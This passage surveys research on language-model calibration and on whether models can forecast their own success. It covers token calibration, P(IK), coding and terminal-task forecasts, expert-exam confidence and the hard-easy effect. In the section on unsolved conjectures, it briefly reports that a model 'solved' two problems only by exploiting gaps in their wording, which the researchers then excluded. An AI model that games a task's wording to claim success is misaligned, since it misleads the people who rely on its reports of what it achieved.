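Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the remaining miscalibration by fitting a correction to the token probabilities of 45 checkpoints from four open model families. The correction lowered the log loss by less than 0.34%, so increasing model size can do little more to reduce miscalibration at the level of single tokens. Larger models reach a lower loss mainly by extracting more information from the context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model could ignore the context and still be perfectly calibrated if it always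 gave each token its overall frequency in the language.

A model whose token probabilities are calibrated may still be poorly calibrated on whole answers, because it can word the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested base models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale. The improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues saw on multiple-choice questions with lettered options therefore does not extend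 to every way of measuring confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain their result by extending the log-loss argument. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making the common answer slightly less likely on all such questions. Pretraining should find such a simple improvement, provided the model can recognize these questions before it starts to write, because the adjustment has to begin with the first token. They proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains, but they assume, plausibly, that pretraining finds the easy improvements. To test the theory, they trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Where this was easy to learn, the original model tended to be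 well calibrated.

The argument covers text that resembles the training data, but a model's own writing drifts away from that data. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models continue passages of prose and code for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared each model's average uncertainty about its next token with its log loss on human text. The two should be equal in a calibrated model, but the uncertainty grew as the models wrote. Greater size did little to prevent this in prose. The fitted trends imply that a model ten times larger has a calibration error about 11% smaller on prose and 50% smaller on code.

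Perfect calibration on human text would not make a base model good at forecasting its own success, because log loss trains it to predict what people wrote. If a prompt asks "How likely are you to answer this correctly?", the best continuation is whatever a person would plausibly have written, and the pretraining text does not record which questions this model will get right. The probabilities the model assigns to its answers do carry information about success, and work by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that much of this information is present before the model writes anything. But an experimenter has to extract it, either by sampling many answers or by training the model to report it.

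### Judging an answer after writing it

Kadavath and colleagues measured a form of after-the-fact confidence called P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when a new prompt shows it the question with its own answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. They tested models on trivia, arithmetic, supplying the last word of a passage, mathematical word problems and programming.

Without worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, though in the largest model it was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Worked examples mainly improved its calibration and had less effect on AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, by a large amount for short answers and less for programs and written solutions.

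Self-evaluation improved with size in almost all cases. For instance, answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. However, Brier scores on programming did not improve with size, because the smallest models almost never wrote a working program and could score well by giving every program a probability near zero.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from small models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge. Larger models therefore had harder answers to judge when they judged their own, yet they did so more accurately than smaller models judged theirs. This partly answers the objection that models of different sizes have different failures to detect. It does not show that larger models have more self-knowledge, since a model with more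 knowledge of trivia can also spot more wrong answers to trivia questions, whichever model wrote them.

One measure of confidence, the variety among 200 sampled answers, predicted success on programming tasks less well as the models grew. Larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked, so variety was no longer a sign that the model couldn't solve the task.

### Forecasting success before answering

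P(IK) is the only forecast in Kadavath and colleagues' study that models make before answering, and they had to be trained to make it. The researchers considered teaching a model to respond to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage. Early experiments showed no major gain from having the model write out its forecast, so they added a numerical output to the network.

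They set the "I know" and "I don't know" labels in proportion to the right and wrong answers among 30 samples for each TriviaQA question, with ten other questions and answers in the prompt to show the expected format. They then trained the whole network, including the new output, to predict the labels. Training used the output only at the last token of the question, when the model had processed the entire question but had not begun an answer. If 20 of the 30 samples were correct, the average loss for a forecast of p is

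loss = −⅔ log p − ⅓ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = ⅔. This is the same log loss that calibrates token probabilities, but here it applies to the model's own success.

On TriviaQA questions held back from training, the 52-billion-parameter model's forecasts were very well calibrated. Their AUROC was 0.864 for separating questions the model answered correctly in more than half of its samples from the rest. After training on four kinds of task, the AUROC on new questions was 0.873 for trivia, 0.853 for filling in missing words, 0.881 for writing Python functions and 0.987 for arithmetic. The arithmetic figure is high partly because the problems ranged from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers.

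Larger models made better-calibrated forecasts of their own success on trivia. AUROC also rose with size on types of task not included in the training, though calibration on those tasks was often poor. The study tested only four models, all from one company, and did not compare them at equal accuracy.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried a simpler version of the idea on six open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each question, then averaged them separately for the questions it went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. They scored a new question by how far its activations lay along the line from the incorrect average to the correct one. The scores predicted success best and most consistently in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, and larger models needed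 fewer questions to establish the line. But the six models came from three families and most had been through instruction tuning, so size is only one possible reason for these differences.

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen2.5. These models may already have had instruction tuning, so the comparison shows the effect of size more clearly than the effect of pretraining. Before each factual question, the researchers asked the model, "Can you answer this question correctly?" They calculated its forecast as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They then trained the models to make this judgment and measured it again.

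| Parameters | Correct before training | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 billion | 35% | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 3 billion | 39% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 7 billion | 53% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 14 billion | 66% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 billion | 68% | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Before training, the two smallest models predicted their own success barely better than chance, while those with 3 billion parameters or more made useful forecasts when simply asked. Training removed most of the difference. The 32-billion-parameter model's AUROC was 0.29 higher than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's before training and about 0.05 higher afterwards. The smallest model's result is doubtful because training cut its accuracy to 6%. Small models may already have had the relevant information but been unable to use it when asked, or training may have taught them which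 kinds of question are hard.

When Fu and colleagues trained the original models on factual answers, accuracy rose at all six sizes, but the models' forecasts of their own success got worse at five of them, as measured by AUROC. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 12 percentage points in accuracy, while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, almost to chance.

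## Model size and generation in released models

Comparisons of released models can show whether the products people use get better at predicting their own success as they become more capable. They can't isolate the effect of size, because the data and later training also change.

### Advance forecasts on coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran the broadest test of advance forecasts. They tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve it, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt, allowing only a percentage as the reply. They also warned the model that it might have to solve the task later and that failure would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the model attempt each task.

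The researchers set the reasoning budget to zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.1 to stop them from solving the task before giving a forecast. The results describe these models without the reasoning they can normally use on hard tasks. The request for a forecast did not mention this restriction, so some of the newer models may have forecast how well they would do with reasoning.

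Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident. They ordered each family by average score on four tests of ability. Overconfidence fell at every step up the Claude family but showed no trend among the Llama and GPT models. Most models did better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't, as measured by AUROC, but only the Claude models tended to get better at this with capability. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

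The fall in Claude's overconfidence is weaker evidence of better self-assessment than the rise in its AUROC. BigCodeBench was one of the four tests used to rank the models, so higher-ranked models tended to solve more of these same tasks. Their overconfidence would have fallen even if their forecasts had stayed the same. AUROC rises only if the forecasts separate successes from failures better, although each model had its own set of failures to detect. In another experiment, on long software tasks, models that solved more tasks were not usually better at separating their successes from their failures.

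### Learning from failure at equal success rates

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues removed the differences in accuracy between models. They found 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed. They listed every possible sequence of nine tasks in which each task is either solvable or unsolvable (2⁹ = 512 sequences), and filled each place with a random task of the right kind. Across all the sequences, every model could solve exactly half the tasks. GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the sequences, so for these two models they replaced any task that broke the pattern.

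The model received the tasks one at a time as contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. It stated its chance of success on each contract and chose whether to accept. It wrote the program and learned whether the program had passed only if it accepted. All of this stayed in the conversation when the next contract arrived.

Suppose a model accepts a fraction a of the solvable tasks and a fraction b of the unsolvable ones. Since half the tasks are solvable, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

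profit = ½a − ½b

A model that accepts every task earns nothing, while one that accepts only the solvable ones earns 50 cents. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents. A model that had been accepting everything might reach 20 cents just by raising its confidence threshold, without getting any better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

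The models that learned to make money did so mostly in this way. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose, but its AUROC did not. GPT 4.1 barely changed its forecasts and still made almost nothing. The profits of the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 grew substantially between the first and ninth contracts, but their AUROC rose only slightly. AUROC also rose somewhat for most other models, but fell for several of the smaller ones. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

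More capable models tended to learn more from their experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and GPT 4.1 hardly learned at all. The instructions described accepting a contract and then failing as a sign of overconfidence, and advised the model to be "more judicious" afterwards. Models that became more selective may have been following this advice, which also makes it more striking that others did not adjust.

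Acceptance rates fell much more than forecasts did. To explain this, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far, w, and found the confidence threshold p that best separated accepted from declined contracts. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the value that the model's choices imply for a profit of w dollars. A threshold of 80%, for example, would mean that gaining a dollar counts only a quarter as much as losing one. The choices of every model showed some aversion to risk of this sort. If many of a model's forecasts lie just above its threshold, a small drop in confidence can turn many acceptances into refusals. The thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions, which suggests that the forecasts were closely connected to the models' choices. The models lost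 money because their forecasts were too high.

The experiment equalized the success rates by leaving out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. On the remaining tasks, a model could do perfectly by recognizing which Python problems are generally easy or hard. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether capable models respond to failure, but it can't show whether they know more about their own abilities.

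### Advance forecasts on terminal tasks

Suvarna and colleagues compared one large model with two small ones on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time. Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B each have 9 billion, and Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for command-line work. Each model forecast its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the five forecasts. They estimated the model's actual success rate from up to 32 attempts at each task.

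The two task sets were TBLite, with 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89. Each model's mean forecast is approximately its actual success rate plus its overconfidence.

| Tasks | Model | Actual success | Overconfidence (points) | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 86% |
| | Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 77% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62.3% | 15 | 77% |
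| | Tmax-9B | 31.5% | 24 | 56% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 41 | 63% |

GLM-5.2 was much less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B, but only because it succeeded more often. Its average forecasts were higher on both TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1. On TBLite, its success rate was 31 percentage points higher and its average forecast was 6 points higher, so its overconfidence was 25 points lower. If it had made the same average forecast as Qwen3.5-9B, its overconfidence would have been only 7 points on TBLite and close to zero on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

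The two small models show a different pattern. Tmax-9B was 16 points less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B on TBLite, with about 13 points coming from solving more tasks and 3 from lower forecasts. On the harder set, it was 17 points less overconfident, with about 10 points coming from solving more tasks and 7 from lower forecasts. Tmax-9B has the same number of parameters as the model it came from, so its lower forecasts must be due to its further training.

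All three models gave lower forecasts on the harder set. GLM-5.2's mean forecast fell by about 9 points and its success rate by 11. For Tmax-9B the drops were about 22 and 24 points, and for Qwen3.5-9B about 17 and 20. The two small models' forecasts were too high on both sets, but the drop in their forecasts matched the drop in their success rates about as well as the large model's did.

Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Lowering all of a model's forecasts by its average overconfidence reduces its Brier score by the square of that overconfidence. Each model's score can also be compared with the score it would get by always forecasting its own success rate.

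| Model | Brier score | With average overconfidence removed | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

All three models did worse than the constant forecast. With their average overconfidence removed, they all score close to it, and GLM-5.2's small lead could be due to rounding. The forecasts may still separate easy tasks from hard ones. If they rank the tasks well but exaggerate the differences between them, the penalty for exaggeration can cancel the benefit of the ranking. An AUROC would help settle this, but Suvarna and colleagues report only overconfidence and Brier scores.

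The measured overconfidence also depends on the software that passed the model's commands to the computer, which the forecast request did not specify. Depending on the software, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on TBLite ranged from 25% to 43%, and GLM-5.2's ranged from 73% to 84%. At a 25% success rate, Qwen3.5-9B's overconfidence would have been about 55 points instead of 38. In a separate run of three trials with the same software as the main experiment, GLM-5.2 succeeded 79.7% of the time, which would make its overconfidence about 6 points.

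### Confidence stated with an answer

Researchers have tested more models by having them answer a question and state their confidence in the same response. These tests measure confidence after the fact, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts, but they cover several model generations.

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave models questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, and asked for a best guess and a confidence percentage. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, though all four were overconfident. The researchers saw this as consistent with earlier findings that larger models are better calibrated. But the larger models also answered far more questions correctly, which alone could make them appear better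 calibrated. In the main test, where models could decline to answer, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and GPT-4o-mini 8.6%, while o1-preview got 42.7% and o1-mini 8.1%.

The questions also make overconfidence more likely. The writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This favors questions that such models get wrong with high confidence over questions that they would rate as difficult.

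*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) applied the same method to questions in Chinese. Calibration improved with each increase in size among the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Because these models belong to one series, comparing them tests the effect of size more directly than comparing product generations does. Higher accuracy could still explain the improvement, as it could for the OpenAI models. All the models tested were overconfident when they stated confidence above 50%.

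Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions in more than a hundred subjects, allows a comparison over a longer period. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They measured miscalibration with a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ/n)(p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)² )

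The symbols mean the same as in the formula for ECE. This error is at least as large as the difference between a model's overall mean confidence and its accuracy, so the model's mean confidence can't be higher than its accuracy plus the error.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much later model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the same exam. Gemini 3 Pro is in the last row of the table, below the eight models that Phan and colleagues tested.

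| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87 | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82 | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 | 93% |
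| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 96% |

Calibration error fell by 32 points between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but a 36-point rise in accuracy could account for the whole drop. A model that stated 92% confidence on every question would have had an error of 87 at the older model's accuracy and 52 at the newer one's, close to the 88 and 56 in the table. Confidence may have changed, since the last column gives only an upper limit, but these figures aren't evidence that the newer model was better at recognizing its mistakes. Among the early models, only DeepSeek-R1 has an error much lower than its accuracy would suggest.

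Accuracy on this exam is low partly because Phan and colleagues admitted a question only after leading models had failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, had done worse than guessing. In 2025, a model could have had a very low calibration error by stating 5% confidence on every question. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about using calibration error to detect fabricated answers, since a model that is always wrong has an error of zero if it always states 0%.

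Mistakes in the exam also inflated the measured calibration errors. Zhai and colleagues had experts and AI models check the 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on the revised exam, and from 74 to 45 on the corrected questions alone. Some of its apparent overconfidence was therefore due to faulty questions or to right answers that the exam had marked wrong. Such faults probably penalize capable models more, because they more often give right answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong.

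Overconfidence would fall as accuracy rises if models adjusted their confidence too little when questions became harder or easier. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in commercial models, which were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If the same pattern holds across generations, newer models will appear better calibrated on a benchmark as it becomes easier for them, and they may eventually become underconfident on it.

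*ConfidenceBench*, however, compared the confidence stated by 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score of a random guesser who is right one time in four and always states 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about the score a model would get if it stated 100% on every answer and got 37% of them wrong.

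### Ranking questions and ranking whole tasks

A user may want to use a model's confidence to decide which of its answers to check, or which kinds of work to give it. A model can improve at guiding one decision without improving at guiding the other. Suppose a model averages 85% confidence on medical questions and gets 80% of them right, but averages 90% confidence on legal questions and gets 60% right. Within each subject, it may be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, yet its average confidence wrongly suggests that it is better at law than medicine.

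In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) measured both abilities in three released Qwen models on seven multiple-choice tasks. They took confidence from the probability the model gave its preferred option, without asking the model to state a number. The rank correlation in the table compares the ranking of the seven tasks by mean confidence with their ranking by accuracy.

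| Model | AUROC for single questions | ECE for single questions | Rank correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.681 | 0.331 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.756 | 0.238 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.787 | 0.069 | 0.857 |

Qwen3-4B was better than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B at separating right from wrong answers and had a lower ECE, but its confidence ranked the tasks slightly less well. The drop in rank correlation is weak evidence because, with only seven tasks, swapping two neighboring tasks in the confidence order could cause it. Still, better confidence on single questions may not help a user choose between kinds of work.

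Generation had a larger effect than size on ECE. Going from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters within Qwen3 lowered ECE by 0.09, while going from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, a later model of about the same size, lowered it by 0.17. The later model also ranked the tasks best. Its architecture and training both differ from Qwen3's, and Cho and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to either one.

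### Why the trend is clearer in base models

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger base models had better-calibrated answer probabilities and, after training, better forecasts of their own success. The evidence from released models is more mixed, probably partly because researchers measured confidence differently. Kadavath and colleagues trained an output to predict success, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked models to state their chances, which pretraining does not teach them to do accurately. Larger models may contain more information about their chances without expressing it in the number they state.

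The results for Llama models are consistent with this. Barkan and colleagues found that these models' stated forecasts did not improve with capability. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted success from the internal activations of six open models, the predictions were best for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of them. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

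The range of sizes tested also matters. In Fu and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5 models, the largest gain came between 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where untrained forecasts went from almost useless to fairly good. Most of the commercial models in Barkan and colleagues' study are probably well above 3 billion parameters. Differences between them could be small enough that a change in later training would hide any effect of size.

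Training after pretraining may also have damaged forms of confidence that are well calibrated in base models. Wei and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. The two roughly matched for o1-preview, but GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini were less well calibrated than their larger counterparts. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models with a similar method and found that even those with fewer than a billion parameters were usually well calibrated. The difference could come partly from SimpleQA's selection of misleading questions and partly from the later training.

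## Familiar and novel tasks

Large base models were well calibrated on ordinary exam questions, but released models were overconfident on expert exams and command-line tasks. One possible explanation is that larger models are well calibrated on familiar tasks but overconfident on novel ones. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what "novel" means.

A task may be unlike the tasks researchers used to train the model's confidence. It may be unlike anything in the pretraining data, such as a question about an event that happened after the data ended. Or it may be harder than the tasks used for comparison. A task can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others. Adding two small numbers is easy and common in the pretraining text, but it is new to an output trained only to predict success at trivia. A question about last month's village council election may be no harder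 than one about a famous election, but nothing in the pretraining data answers it.

### New to the confidence training

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of their 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) output on trivia alone, and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion (supplying the last word of a passage) and Python functions. They tested the trivia-only version on other kinds of task and compared it with the second version. Neither version's training included grade-school maths problems.

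| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

On every task, the output trained on trivia was better than chance at separating solvable problems from unsolvable ones. It even did better on arithmetic than on trivia, partly because the arithmetic problems varied widely in difficulty. It did much worse on the other three tasks.

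The forecasts could be poorly calibrated even when they ranked problems well. Adding arithmetic to the training data raised AUROC on arithmetic only from 0.928 to 0.987, but it cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. The trivia-trained output could already rank these problems, so most of the improvement must have come from better calibration. Story completion was an extreme case, where the trivia-trained output had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than forecasting 50% for every passage. It scored so badly because it gave nearly every passage a low chance of success, even though the model often supplied the right word.

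The forecasts on new tasks were mostly too low, which is the opposite of what the claim implies. Calibration and AUROC on these tasks generally improved as the models grew, though calibration on story completion remained very poor.

Training on four tasks instead of one improved both discrimination and calibration on grade-school maths, but the forecasts went from mostly too low to too high. Model size and the maths problems were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the change. A more likely explanation is that the level of the output's forecasts has to be learned from examples, and success rates on one kind of task are a poor guide to those on another.

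The model itself was already familiar with the tasks. About 10% of its pretraining text was code, for instance, so it had seen plenty of Python. The results therefore qualify the claim without settling it, because they show how a trained forecast performs on kinds of task that were missing from its own training, but not how it performs when the model hasn't seen them either.

P(IK) generalised to some changes in the input. Although the training questions came without supporting material, P(IK) rose when the prompt included a useful hint for a maths problem or a document that answered a trivia question. It also changed appropriately when hints were misleading.

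Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar limit in more recent open models. Their activation-based scores, fitted to trivia questions, also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' own stated forecasts. The scores predicted success poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports comparable results for confidence in answers already given, using probes on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Probes trained on either of two sets of maths problems worked well on the other set, but they were less well calibrated on harder competition problems, and transfer from logic puzzles to maths was unreliable.

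### Unsolved conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) collected a model's forecasts of its own success on problems that nobody had solved. The researchers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with differential equations. Half were to be obscure and half moderately well known, and the model had to think it had at least a 50% chance of settling each one. It stated its chance of success on every conjecture, then spent about three weeks on the list, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers had every successful argument written out in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

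They excluded 13 conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and the model solved two only by exploiting gaps in the wording. The results for the other 87 were as follows.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
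| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The mean forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351. A constant forecast of 0.103, the actual success rate, would have scored about 0.093, and even a constant 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

The AUROC of 0.714 suggests that the forecasts carried some information. Lowering every forecast by the average overconfidence of 51 points reduces the Brier score to about 0.087, slightly better than the constant. But there were only nine successes, some from closely related conjectures. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled related problems together to account for this, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance. They also did not establish that the model put equal effort into every conjecture. If it worked harder on those it rated highly, the forecasts would look more informative than they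 were.

The model often overestimated how much of a proof a promising first step completed. It gave its highest forecast, 90%, to a conjecture that it reduced to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

The model also chose the problems itself, which makes overconfidence look worse. Suppose a model considers 1,000 problems. Its true chance of success is 30% on 800 of them and 50% on the other 200. Its forecasts have random errors. In each group, half are 20 points too high and half are 20 points too low. Overall, the mean forecast and the success rate are both 34%, so the model is not overconfident on average. Now it keeps only the problems with a forecast of at least 50%. These are 400 problems with a true chance of 30% and a forecast of 50%, and 100 with a true chance of 50% and a forecast of 70%. Their mean forecast is 54%, but the model will still solve only 34% of them, because it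 kept only problems whose forecasts were too high.

The forecasts are still overconfident, because a model calibrated at every level would solve at least half of the problems to which it gave a 50% or higher chance of success. The study contains no forecasts below 50%, so it can't be used to estimate how overconfident the model would be on open problems in general.

The study can't show a trend with scale either, because it tested only one model. Measuring a trend would require several models of different sizes to forecast their success on the same problems. Someone else would have to choose those problems, since each model might otherwise choose different ones. The study also can't separate novelty from difficulty. The model had no published solutions to recall, but experts in the field had also either failed to solve the conjectures or overlooked them.

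### The hard-easy effect

Of the 92 conjectures that were still open when the model made its forecasts, 46 were obscure and 46 were better known. The model solved eight of the obscure conjectures (17%) and one of the better-known ones (2%). Its mean forecast, calculated from the published list, was 65% for the obscure conjectures and 58% for the better-known ones, a difference of only 7 percentage points compared with 15 for its success rate.

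Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect: as difficulty changes, confidence moves less than success does.

Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval to measure the effect in language models. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. After reasoning briefly and guessing, it states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, so the test measures after-the-fact confidence. Changing the margin changes the difficulty but keeps the same kind of question.

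US government life tables give the true chance of success. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

P(success) = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, summed from i = k − r to i = k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. The researchers could therefore compare each stated confidence with a probability instead of a single outcome.

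Across 11 models, mean confidence at a margin of one year was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. At 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true chance 92.0%. A straight line through these two points is approximately

confidence = 29% + 0.56 × success rate

and it crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at a success rate of about 66%.

Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise. Confidence is an imperfect signal of success, so when task difficulty changes, confidence changes less than the success rate does. A model can show the effect even with an ECE of zero. If it always forecasts its overall success rate, for example, it will be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Lowering all its forecasts would not fix this, because the problem is poor discrimination between tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail.

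LifeEval also showed a large difference between reasoning models and the others, which the researchers call chat models. The last column gives the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best possible guess's chance of success.

| Models | Mean success | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
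| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (reasoning) | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Because the models guessed about as well as the task allows, a slope of 1 means confidence did not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means it fell as fast as the success rate. When a question became 10 points harder, the reasoning models lowered their confidence by about 8 points on average and the chat models by about 3. Claude Haiku 3 hardly lowered its confidence at all. Nearly all the models had about the same success rate, so differences in accuracy have little effect on this comparison, unlike most comparisons between models.

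It is less clear that reasoning training caused the difference. The chat group included older and smaller models, and some reasoning models seem to have remembered the life tables. An AI judge found strong signs of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses but only 0.7% of DeepSeek-V3's. Remembering the tables would hardly improve the guesses, which were already close to the best possible, but a model could use them to set its confidence. Memory of the tables can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never showed such signs, and its slope was still 0.18 on the 692 questions where the judge found no evidence of the tables in its response.

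Researchers can mistake the hard-easy effect for an effect of novelty. Models might succeed 90% of the time on a familiar benchmark and 30% of the time on a new one. If their confidence followed the LifeEval line, it would average about 79% on the familiar benchmark and 46% on the new one. The models would be underconfident by 11 points on the first and overconfident by 16 points on the second, even if their training data covered both subjects equally.

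Another part of the same study shows how much overconfidence and underconfidence depend on the success rate. On logic questions from a US law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and stated 86% confidence. On the same 86 questions, the reasoning model o3 was right 97% of the time and stated 82% confidence. GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points and o3 was underconfident by 15, although their stated confidence differed by only 4 points. Someone who saw only GPT-4o's result might have attributed its overconfidence to the questions being unfamiliar.

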